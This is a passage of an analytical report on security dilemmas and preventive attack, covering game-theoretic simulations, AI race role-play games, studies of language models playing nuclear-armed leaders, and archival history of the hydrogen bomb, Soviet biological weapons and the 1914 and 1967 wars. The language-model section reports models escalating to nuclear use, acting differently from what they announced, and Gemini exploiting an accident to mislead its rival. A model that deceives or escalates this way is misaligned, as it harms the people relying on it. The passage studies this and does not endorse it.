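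| Chance it sees of being overtaken | Both selfish, and both know it | Both reluctant, and both know it | Both reluctant, but each sees a 50% chance that the other is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 25–50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50–75% | 100% | 0% | 3–6% |
| 75–100% | 100% | 0% | 14–23% |

The paper's title claims more than these results show. At level 1, a reluctant civilisation attacked more often the surer it was of being overtaken, because it assumed that its rival acted at random and might attack at any time once it was stronger. At level 2, it never attacked, because it understood that a reluctant rival would gain nothing by attacking a former leader that could no longer hurt it. Higher-order reasoning therefore removed the attacks when motives were known. Doubt about motives brought some of them back, but Kuusela and Roy tested this only at level 2, so the test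 can't show whether deeper reasoning made matters worse.

The 23% rate is also very uncertain. Its margin of error is nearly 25 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to nearly half. A safer conclusion is that doubt about motives leads to some attacks, since the same method produced none when motives were known.

The stronger side's beliefs about what the weaker side believed made no visible difference. It attacked because of two first-order beliefs, that the weaker side might be selfish and that it would probably overtake the stronger side. Kuusela and Roy call the attacks pre-emptive, but in this report's terms they are preventive. The rules leave little room for preemption because only the stronger side can do any harm, so at no point could both sides gain by going first.

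The weaker side also hid more often when it could not tell whether the stronger side was selfish. It did so between 31% and 50% of the time, with a margin of about 20 points, compared with at most 8% when each side knew that the other was reluctant. A harmless state may therefore have good reason to be secretive, although secrecy also makes it harder for a rival to judge how fast the state is growing.

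Kuusela and Roy acknowledge that real civilisations might be able to send a message as simple as "I am not a threat", and might not know one another's locations. Attacks in their model are also instantaneous and always complete. They cite Janne Korhonen's argument that real uncertainties would deter an attacker. The target might outgrow the attacker before the strike arrives, survivors might want revenge, and other civilisations might notice and decide they do not want the attacker as a neighbour.

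### Players nobody has seen

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considers the possibility of unnoticed onlookers. The paper examines the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation should strike any other civilisation as soon as it detects one. Dam found that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of the question assume a fixed set of players. In the new model, no player can be sure that it has found everyone nearby.

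Suppose a player finds a neighbour that is certain to attack it, and calculates how long it can expect to survive over three steps. Even if nobody attacks, the player has only a 90% chance of surviving each step. Each attack by the neighbour destroys the player 99% of the time, while the player's own strike destroys the neighbour 90% of the time. If there are no other players, the player survives an average of 2.63 steps by striking first and 1.91 by doing nothing, so striking looks much better.

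Now add a third party that the player has not seen. It will destroy the neighbour anyway, before the neighbour can attack. It will then help the player if the player has held back, and attack it if the player has struck. Striking is the worse choice in that world, and nothing the player has observed rules it out. Dam proves that striking remains the better choice on average, whatever else the player believes, only if the chance that an unseen party intervenes is no higher than

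*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

Here *m* is the advantage of striking if nobody else intervenes, *a* is the chance of getting through a quiet step, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. In the example this is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 44.5%. It falls to 39.8% with six later steps and to 3.9% with two hundred, because a longer future gives an unseen party more time to help or do harm.

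The limit is below a half for any course of action, including doing nothing and cooperating, unless the player knows that every other course would destroy it. The result is therefore not an argument for restraint. Under the further assumption that the player knows its neighbour completely and expects no help from strangers, cooperation can do better than the other courses, and its limit can approach 100%.

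In the basic game, arming is always the right choice against a rival that is certain to arm. Dam shows that this can fail if there may be other, unseen parties. Above the limit, however, the theorem shows only that not arming would be better under some belief about the unseen party, and that belief could be strange. A government usually has some evidence about how bystanders would react, and it knows which other governments exist. The closest parallel on Earth is perhaps a secret weapons programme in a third country.

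### Playing out an AI race

Human players have motives that no programmer gave them. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Players compete to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, all teams commit to their actions at the same time and may keep some secret.

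The states often started to negotiate only when the race was nearly over, and under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. When they did draft a hurried agreement, one side often broke it, and the session ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

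In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched a preventive attack to keep the leader from finishing. The facilitators think these players felt justified because, without a treaty protecting their autonomy, the leader's success could look like a threat to their country's existence. The facilitators also found that military build-ups could be less destabilising than growth in cyber power. They suggest this could be because armies grow in public, while a team can improve its ability to hack in secret.

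These patterns are hard to weigh because Gruetzemacher and colleagues give few counts. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They acknowledge this, and also that their players were mostly educated Europeans and North Americans, who were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

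Several features of the game also make broken agreements more likely. Each team has its own victory conditions, and the paper describes the game as implicitly zero-sum. A facilitator who asks a team in private whether it wants to cheat suggests the idea. Because the session is about to end, a team that breaks its word loses no future cooperation. Most importantly, the paper does not report whether the teams that cheated feared that the other side would cheat or simply wanted to win. In the first case they were playing a stag hunt, and in the second a prisoner's dilemma.

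### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play the same game hundreds of times and write down their reasons. An early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for much of this work. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how five models in that study responded to one another over a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. Every model escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that escalation was still less common than peaceful action, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

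The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the design to measure legal and moral harm rather than models' beliefs about a rival.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of a model simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Each model played four versions of the game, 20 times each. In the basic version, the players don't know how many rounds there will be.

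| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in round 1 | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three players | 81% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Known end after ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Players can send messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

The prompts ranked attacking a peaceful rival above mutual restraint. Chupilkin calls this a security dilemma, but the ranking is that of a prisoner's dilemma, so restraint can be worthwhile only if it may lead to more peaceful rounds. When both sides know which round is last, they should attack in that round because none follow it. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first. Some models wrote out this reasoning, and Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic version, went to war in all 20 of its games with a known end.

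First-round wars fell from 51 to 33 when players could send messages. Nothing a player had read can explain this, because players see each other's messages only from the following round. Since nearly all the wars began in round 1, Chupilkin's explanation for the overall drop in wars, signalling and reciprocity, is doubtful. The prospect of talking later may have made the models more willing to risk not attacking in round 1. The wording of the prompt also changed, which may have had an effect.

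In its private reasoning, GPT-5 explained one first-round attack in the basic version by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This is an extreme form of caution, because a player that considers only its worst outcome will attack however unlikely that outcome is. Chupilkin classed 28% of the written reasons in the basic version as precautionary or preemptive and 51% as attempts at cooperation. These shares do not represent the typical game, because a peaceful game yields 20 written reasons and a first-round war only two. The 35% of games that stayed peaceful therefore supplied about 84% of the reasons.

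Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded models' beliefs much more fully than Chupilkin, who did not ask how likely they thought an attack was. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Before each move, a model had to judge how well its rival could predict its behaviour and assess its honesty (second-order beliefs). It then forecast the rival's next action, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one it announced. Payne scored the actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

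On average, GPT-5.2 expected its rivals to act 43 points more mildly than they did, while Gemini expected them to act 55 points more aggressively. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Payne suggests that Gemini's tendency to overestimate its opponents' aggression may explain its aggressive responses. That would fit the theory, but three models are too few to test it.

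Some of the models' errors came from assuming that their rivals thought as they did. Once a crisis turned nuclear, Claude usually went further than it had announced, which Payne regards as a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. An earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and could not model meaningful differences between opponents. The newer models described their rivals differently, and often accurately, but these descriptions stopped being accurate when a deadline changed a rival's behaviour. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline, partly because its opponents had come to expect restraint.

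In a game against Gemini, Claude described the security dilemma, writing that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and chose to de-escalate. But the prompt had already told Claude that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". A game like this can show how a model acts when told that an attack is coming, but not how two rivals would come to believe it without being told.

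The rest of the design also favours aggression. Territory is zero-sum, and the side that takes the more aggressive action gains some, so no outcome rewards both sides for restraint. This may partly explain why no model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. The profiles also warned one side that its rival had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes what models decide. Twenty-one games are too few to average out such differences.

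Payne also built in accidents, so that any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. Only that model knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. They resemble the private misreadings that can trap two peaceful states in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, except that here the side that caused the alarm knows what went wrong and can explain it in a public statement. In several of the examples that Payne quotes, the models chose to exploit the accident instead. Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, reasoned that the accident had probably made it look more reckless to its rival than it was, and decided to use this to secure its territorial gains. A security-seeker in a stag hunt would want to correct such a belief, but Gemini was competing for territory and had a reason not to.

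## Archives on weapons programmes: the hydrogen bomb and Soviet biological weapons

Players in a laboratory or a simulation can look up the payoffs, but the officials deciding about the hydrogen bomb had to argue about them. Many of the letters and memoranda from that debate are now public. The Soviet records are much thinner, especially on biological weapons.

### The American decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had expected it to take four or five years, but the news still shocked Washington, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by Herbert York, a physicist who once ran the Livermore weapons laboratory. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", in which an atomic bomb would set off fusion in a much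 cheaper fuel. It was expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American scientists had worked on the theory for seven years, without much urgency or any practical result.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered at the end of October whether the US Atomic Energy Commission should pursue a hydrogen bomb. None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme, although they thought an all-out effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build it. They feared that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that the radioactivity from a few very large bombs might have global effects. They argued that an American programme would not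 deter the Soviet Union from building the weapon, and that if Moscow ever used one, the existing American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon evil in any light and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because instruments outside a country would probably detect a test there. The whole committee had agreed that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it. A country could therefore do the theoretical work in secret but would find it hard to finish the weapon undetected.

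In terms of the basic game, the six were arguing about *l*, the loss from restraining alone, which was small if atomic bombs were an adequate reply. Cutting *l* from 2 to 0.1, with the other payoffs unchanged, raises the trust threshold from 20% to 83%. If *l* is below zero, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to arm. The six also feared a disaster that would hit everyone, which can make a cautious state hold back. Fermi and Rabi treated the problem more like a stag hunt.

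David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sent President Truman the views of its five members in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed the Super. Smyth called refusing to build it a gesture of good faith, and pointed out that this would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean thought a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have no good effect on the Kremlin.

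Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, added a second-order belief, that Moscow would doubt a public renunciation: "I do not think the statement will be credited in the Kremlin." If he was right, renunciation would expose the United States without making the Soviet Union any less afraid. He also turned Smyth's point around, warning that if Washington changed its mind later, in a delicate situation, Moscow might take the reversal as a statement of hostile intent. He reported newer studies which found that it would take many hundreds of these bombs to pollute the atmosphere dangerously, not the ten or so that the commission had mentioned to Truman.

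Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, disputed the claim that atomic bombs were an adequate reply. By his figures, it would take 143 of them to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. If the Super added so little, he asked, why single it out for objection? He knew that Moscow and Leningrad each covered only about 120 square miles or less, but he saw many other targets, such as fleets, armies and groups of air bases. He considered catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. A loss that large puts the trust threshold close to zero. McMahon dismissed a Soviet promise without inspection as a "mere paper pledge", and saw little use in detecting a Soviet test if the United States was by then far behind.

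According to the encyclopedia article *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the military chiefs were also sure that the Soviet Union would pursue the weapon even if the United States held back, and warned that it might see American restraint as a weakness to exploit. Gordon Arneson, who advised the State Department on atomic energy, later told the Truman Library that he, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and two colleagues had felt "there really wasn't any choice", since the Soviet Union would certainly build the bomb if the United States did not.

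Truman agreed. In his 31 January *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he said that work on the weapon would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Nobody proposed Fermi and Rabi's pledge to Moscow, so the belief that it would fail went untested. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a strategy review Truman ordered at the same time, described the Soviet Union as driven by "a new fanatic faith" to impose its authority on the rest of the world. This nearly fits the definition of a committed aggressor. The review dates from April, so it is better evidence of how Washington saw its rival than of why Truman decided as he did in January.

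### What Moscow was doing

Soviet physicists had studied the hydrogen bomb since 1945, with help from spies. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the turning point came on 13 March 1948, when Klaus Fuchs handed a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of an American design. Fuchs was a German-born physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb. Stalin received a translation in April, and the Soviet leaders took it as direct evidence of potentially major American advances. On 10 June they ordered their weapons laboratory to study a hydrogen bomb and set up a second team of theorists. The team included Andrei Sakharov, then 27.

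Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* similarly reports that the Soviet leaders saw Fuchs's papers as proof of an intensive American effort. There was no such effort. According to McMahon, American plans at about that time envisaged a Super in 1958. The Soviet leaders had excellent information about American physics but drew the wrong conclusion from it about American policy. Their 1948 order therefore rested at least partly on a false first-order belief, which Truman's decision then made true.

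McMahon was right that Soviet scientists were already working on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's committee had been reluctant to see the United States "take the initiative", but the Soviet order to work on the bomb was by then 16 months old. Strauss overestimated Soviet progress when he suggested that the project might be well along to completion. Sakharov had devised the Layer Cake, a bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium, in the autumn of 1948, but at the end of 1949 it was still a design on paper.

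The Soviet programme then sped up. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* describes how, within four days of Truman's announcement, a government committee met to discuss it. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered a one-megaton Layer Cake bomb weighing up to five tons, to be ready in 1954. The timing suggests a reaction to Truman, but the weapons laboratory had held a week of meetings on its atomic and hydrogen bomb work in June 1949, so a similar order may have been coming anyway.

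Fear of the United States was not the only motive for the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In July 1950 the laboratory's scientific council considered an atomic bomb of several hundred kilotons, which it regarded as fully competitive with the Layer Cake. The council decided that this bomb could not replace the hydrogen bomb, because only the hydrogen bomb offered virtually unlimited energy. Von Hippel (2017) notes that Sakharov, like many American scientists, justified the work by the danger that the other side would get a monopoly. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes him admitting that the chance to do "superb physics" was also a reason, though not the main one.

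Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the bomb project, already understood what the hydrogen bomb could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen an American halt to work on the weapon as either a cunning trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed ahead in both cases, to avoid the trap or to take advantage of the mistake.

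If Sakharov was right, Strauss's second-order belief was correct, and so was the Joint Chiefs' warning about weakness. But the two reactions Sakharov describes have different causes. A government that suspects a trick arms out of fear, and convincing evidence of a halt might change its mind. If it instead sees the halt as weakness, it believes the halt is real and arms anyway, which makes it a committed aggressor. Sakharov thought Stalin's government would have reacted in one of these two ways, so reassurance would have had little chance of working.

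Sakharov could not know what Stalin was thinking, however. He was 28 when Truman made his decision, had not yet moved to the weapons laboratory, and wrote his account decades later, after he had become a dissident. But York, who defended Oppenheimer's committee, also assumed for the sake of argument that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. The American belief that Moscow would go ahead was probably true, and it would be hard to present this case as two security-seekers frightened by a misunderstanding. The Soviet belief of 1948 was more clearly mistaken, but there is no good evidence that correcting it would have stopped the programme for long.

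Soviet secrecy made it harder for Americans to judge Soviet intentions. Arneson recalled that Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he had refused a disarmament proposal because inspection would have revealed how weak the country was. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of aggressive plans, since a frightened government also has a reason to hide, as the weaker civilisation does in the space simulations.

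### What a delay would have cost

Even if Moscow was certain to build the hydrogen bomb, the United States might have lost little by waiting. York worked through two alternative histories, which he called the most probable and the worst plausible. In both, the United States follows the committee's advice in 1950 and the Soviet Union does not.

| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
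|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet test of a bomb partly powered by fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the Soviet test of August 1953 alerts the United States, which then starts its own crash programme. York thought this programme would have taken no longer than the real one, and probably less time, because better computers and results from small fusion experiments were available by then. Meanwhile, the United States would have had a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs and a very powerful 500-kiloton one, which it tested in November 1952. York argued that even in the worst case, a few months' difference in the date of the first test would not have mattered, because it usually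 takes several years to go from a prototype to a large number of weapons. He concluded that the common belief that the result would have been a disaster was "almost surely wrong".

York also saw a possible gain from waiting. Without the American programme, the hydrogen bomb might not have been invented until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, who were both more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He thought the chance of a successful agreement was much less than even, but that the benefit was worth a small risk.

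If there was a 5% chance of Soviet restraint, holding back was the better choice only if the loss *l* was less than a nineteenth of what the United States would lose by arming against a restrained rival. With the numbers in the basic game's table, *l* would have to be below about 0.026, whereas the table sets it at 2. York's alternatives make so small a loss conceivable, but officials in 1950 had no way to know that a later crash programme would succeed on time. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not come up with the design that made the real superbomb work until 1951. A cautious government would have given up a good deal to avoid relying on being lucky again.

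The longer Soviet delay in York's most probable alternative rests on his view that the American tests showed Soviet scientists that a better design existed. Goncharov's account, written after Soviet documents became available, partly supports this. After the American test of November 1952, Beria only demanded more effort on the Layer Cake. But the very large American explosion of March 1954 convinced Soviet scientists that an effective method existed, and they found it within weeks. They had already begun to look for a two-stage bomb before the 1952 test, and in January 1954 Sakharov and a colleague sketched one that lacked only the crucial idea of using radiation to compress the fusion fuel. American restraint would probably have slowed the Soviet Union down, though perhaps by less than York estimated.

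### A ban and a secret expansion

The United States did not stop first on the hydrogen bomb, but it did on biological weapons. It ended its offensive programme on 25 November 1969, destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, and converted its facilities. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the text the two superpowers negotiated left out two important parts of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

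At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation, ran much of it, and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Bangor Daily News reported in 2012 that the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979, an accident at a plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores over a residential area and killed at least 68 people.

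Part of the reason may have been a false belief that the United States had helped to create. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After the United States halted its offensive biological programme in November 1969, they sent messages through a double agent saying that the programme was secretly continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

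In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the operation combined misperception with misunderstanding. Soviet officials who believed the messages would see genuine restraint as a cover for arming, and most American officials, unaware of the messages, could not understand why Moscow might distrust the halt. If a Soviet planner began with a 5% suspicion, a report about five times as likely to come from a real secret programme as from a hoax would have raised that suspicion past the 20% threshold of the basic game.

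Whether the messages had this effect is uncertain. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent more than a decade on their 2012 history of the programme, called the operation a horrendous mistake. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they thought it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme, which gave the Soviet one "impetus, if not legitimacy". The Bangor Daily News reported that, according to the book, Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same.

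Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that he did not think the deception had affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He based this view on interviews with Soviet officials and senior scientists. The two accounts are compatible if the false belief raised the output of one weapon but did not cause the whole programme. Leitenberg also mentioned Central Committee documents that never refer to the deception. This omission is weak evidence, because the documents date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision to expand. Russian archives on the subject remain closed, and the book's Soviet testimony comes mainly from about a dozen scientists.

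The deception was at most one of several causes of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme began in 1928, when, by Leitenberg's account, no other country had one. A small group of senior scientists, military officers and arms industry officials kept it going. Soviet aircraft could not deliver the weapons to the continental United States outside Alaska, so the targets would have been Europe, NATO forces there and China. This makes simple retaliation a less likely purpose, though it does not rule out fear of an American programme, since American troops were in Europe. Soviet officials who said they feared American germ weapons are also hard to believe without other evidence, because their government had made false public accusations about such weapons since 1949.

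Leitenberg points out that Soviet intelligence never located an American biological weapons programme between 1971 and 1992. Two decades of finding nothing should have weakened the belief that one existed. But the Soviet Union was hiding dozens of its own facilities, and for much of that time American intelligence on them was poor. Soviet officials who knew how well their own side could hide would have had some reason to doubt that a failed search meant there was no American programme.

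### A treaty without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention could not show either rival whether the other was developing weapons. Without inspections, a state that planned to cheat could sign as easily as one that planned to comply. Cheating was also harder to detect than with the hydrogen bomb, because a bomb test would be detectable from far away, while a laboratory can grow anthrax without producing any signal that reaches foreign instruments.

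To illustrate what inspection might have added, suppose that Soviet planners saw a 30% chance of a secret American programme. If their spies had a 10% chance of finding such a programme and found nothing, the estimate would fall only to about 28%. If inspectors had a 50% chance of finding it and found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 18%, just below the threshold of the basic game. That lower estimate could have changed the planners' decision only if they were security-seekers. If they were committed aggressors, the benefit of inspection would have been to give Washington a better chance of catching the Soviet programme.

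The United States was in fact the only side that restrained itself, under a treaty it could not verify, which in principle is the worst outcome in the basic game. But the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons, and the United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had likewise relied on atomic bombs when it argued that the United States could safely do without the hydrogen bomb. It is impossible to tell from peacetime how large the loss would have been in a war, when the Soviet programme's reserve plants would have gone into production.

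The West learned about the programme mainly from insiders. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain, and the following March the American and British governments asked Moscow to close the programme. By July 1991 they had raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Soviet documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, though he repeatedly denied it existed. Gorbachev, Kydd's main example of a leader who built trust through costly signals, was therefore cheating on another treaty at the same time. His withdrawals from Europe may still have been sincere, but they gave the West no information about the laboratories. A small group ran these in secret, and Gorbachev was too weak politically, or too unwilling, to shut them down.

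Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. That September, Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to the defence ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators then stalled the talks until they ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three of the ministry's laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and he said there was no way to know whether they were continuing offensive work.

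## Archives on wars and war scares: 1914, 1967 and 1983

The American hydrogen bomb and the Soviet anthrax plants alarmed governments for decades, but no government went to war over them. The claim that fear of attack can make a peaceful state attack first goes further. Political scientists have counted wars to try to find out how often this happens.

### How many wars begin in fear

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter searched the interstate wars since 1816 for preemptive ones. He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected the other side to attack soon. He found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

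Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, defends only one of these three cases, the Israeli attack of 1967. China feared that American troops would attack it once they reached the Yalu River on the Korean border, but Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. If fear was China's main motive, as Reiter's rule requires, a false first-order belief brought China into the Korean War.

Reiter attributes the small number largely to politics. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor, and the support it loses may matter more than the military gain. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of Israel, which decided not to strike Egypt first in October 1973 because the political damage would outweigh a considerable military advantage.

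Betts gives a different reason. Rivals can rarely tell whether the other side's preparations are aggressive or precautionary, and the harm from starting a war is certain while the enemy's attack is not. The same kind of doubt made cautious states arm in the basic game, but arming against a peaceful rival wastes money and goodwill, whereas attacking one starts a war. Suppose that peace is worth 1, striking first −3, a simultaneous attack −4 and being struck first −5. A state should then hold back unless it is more than 80% sure that the other side is about to attack. With the payoffs of the basic game, a 20% chance that its rival would arm was enough to make it arm.

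The right comparison for the three wars is also unclear. They make up about 4% of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 on one standard list. The number of crises in which both sides feared a surprise attack would be a more useful comparison, but it is much harder to establish. If there were only ten such crises, three of them ending in war would be a bad record.

Other ways of counting give a larger share. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) counts a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the status quo began it against a state trying to revise it. The labels come from databases that classify each state in a dispute. Depending on the coding rules, such wars made up 19% to 33% of the 79, with a best estimate of 29%, and the share was higher after 1945 than in the nineteenth century. The attackers had less than half the power of the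 states they attacked, which Lindley reads as a sign of desperation.

The databases do not record how imminent a threat seemed, so Lindley cannot separate preemption from prevention. The main rule also excludes wars between two contented states that frightened each other, the case that matters most for the security dilemma.

Lebow gives fear a smaller role in *The Past and Future of War*. He concludes that states have fought mostly for standing, with security a secondary cause, and that the largest wars usually came from misjudging a rival's resolve or strength. By contrast, *Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that people tend to forget preemptive and preventive wars. It also treats the American atomic bomb project as a preemptive race against a supposed German one, though this is preemption only in the broad sense in which building a weapon counts as arming.

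All these counts depend on judging motives, and the governments involved are unreliable sources on their own motives. Betts observes that victims always call an attack aggression, while the attackers call it prevention or preemption.

### July 1914

Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the murder of its heir, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, on 28 June 1914. Germany promised its support in early July, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation two days later. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and then invaded Belgium.

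In 1914, armies needed weeks to call up reservists and carry them to the frontier by rail. A country that started late risked facing a fully assembled army before its own was ready. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, which could work only while Russia was still assembling its forces. The plan also required German troops to enter Belgium within days of mobilising, so for Germany mobilisation practically meant war.

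Russian troops, by contrast, could wait at the frontier. On 31 July the Tsar telegraphed the Kaiser that Russia could not stop its military preparations, but that its troops would do nothing provocative while talks continued. He seems to have hoped that Germany would see the mobilisation as a precaution. If so, this was a false second-order belief, and a damaging one, because the German plan left no time to find out whether his assurance was sincere. Historians disagree about how well Russian ministers understood this feature of the German plan.

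Betts reads the 1914 crisis as a spiral. Once one great power began to mobilise, the others had to follow or risk suffering a first strike or abandoning an ally. On this reading, mobilisation timetables and mistaken hopes of a short, successful campaign caused the war.

Those hopes rested on a false belief about weapons. Many staff officers thought that the attacker had a large advantage, which trench warfare soon showed to be wrong. In the basic game, a government that thinks its rival has a 30% chance of arming should arm if it would lose 2 by being left behind, but hold back if it would lose 0.5. Generals who overrated the attack could therefore push a government into war even if it judged its rival correctly. The 1914 case may not generalise, though. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, judged the evidence that an advantage for the attacker causes war to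 be very mixed.

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders had wanted the First World War, or at least accepted it. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that if war was coming, sooner was better. Russia was due to finish a large expansion of its army in 1917, after which Germany's plan to defeat France before turning to Russia would probably have been hopeless.

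The order of events in the last week before the war partly supports this view. Levy notes in *Preventive War* that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise, yet let Russia mobilise first. A government that mainly feared being attacked first would not have given its rival a head start. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, had a political reason to wait, because the German public would more readily support a war that Russia seemed to have started.

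If Fischer is right, Russia's fear of Germany was largely justified, and reassurance from St Petersburg would not have kept the peace. But mobilization timetables and German ambition could both have mattered. A government that expects to fight within a few years anyway has little reason to resist generals who say that every hour counts. Reiter's first case, the war of 1914, is therefore at most partly preemptive.

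### June 1967

The 1967 crisis began in mid-May, when the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. An Egyptian general went to look and found no sign of a buildup, but President Nasser had already started sending troops into the Sinai and continued to do so. He asked the United Nations to withdraw its peacekeepers, and on 22 May announced that he was closing the Strait of Tiran, Israel's sea route to the south. Israel had said for years that it would treat this as a cause for war. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

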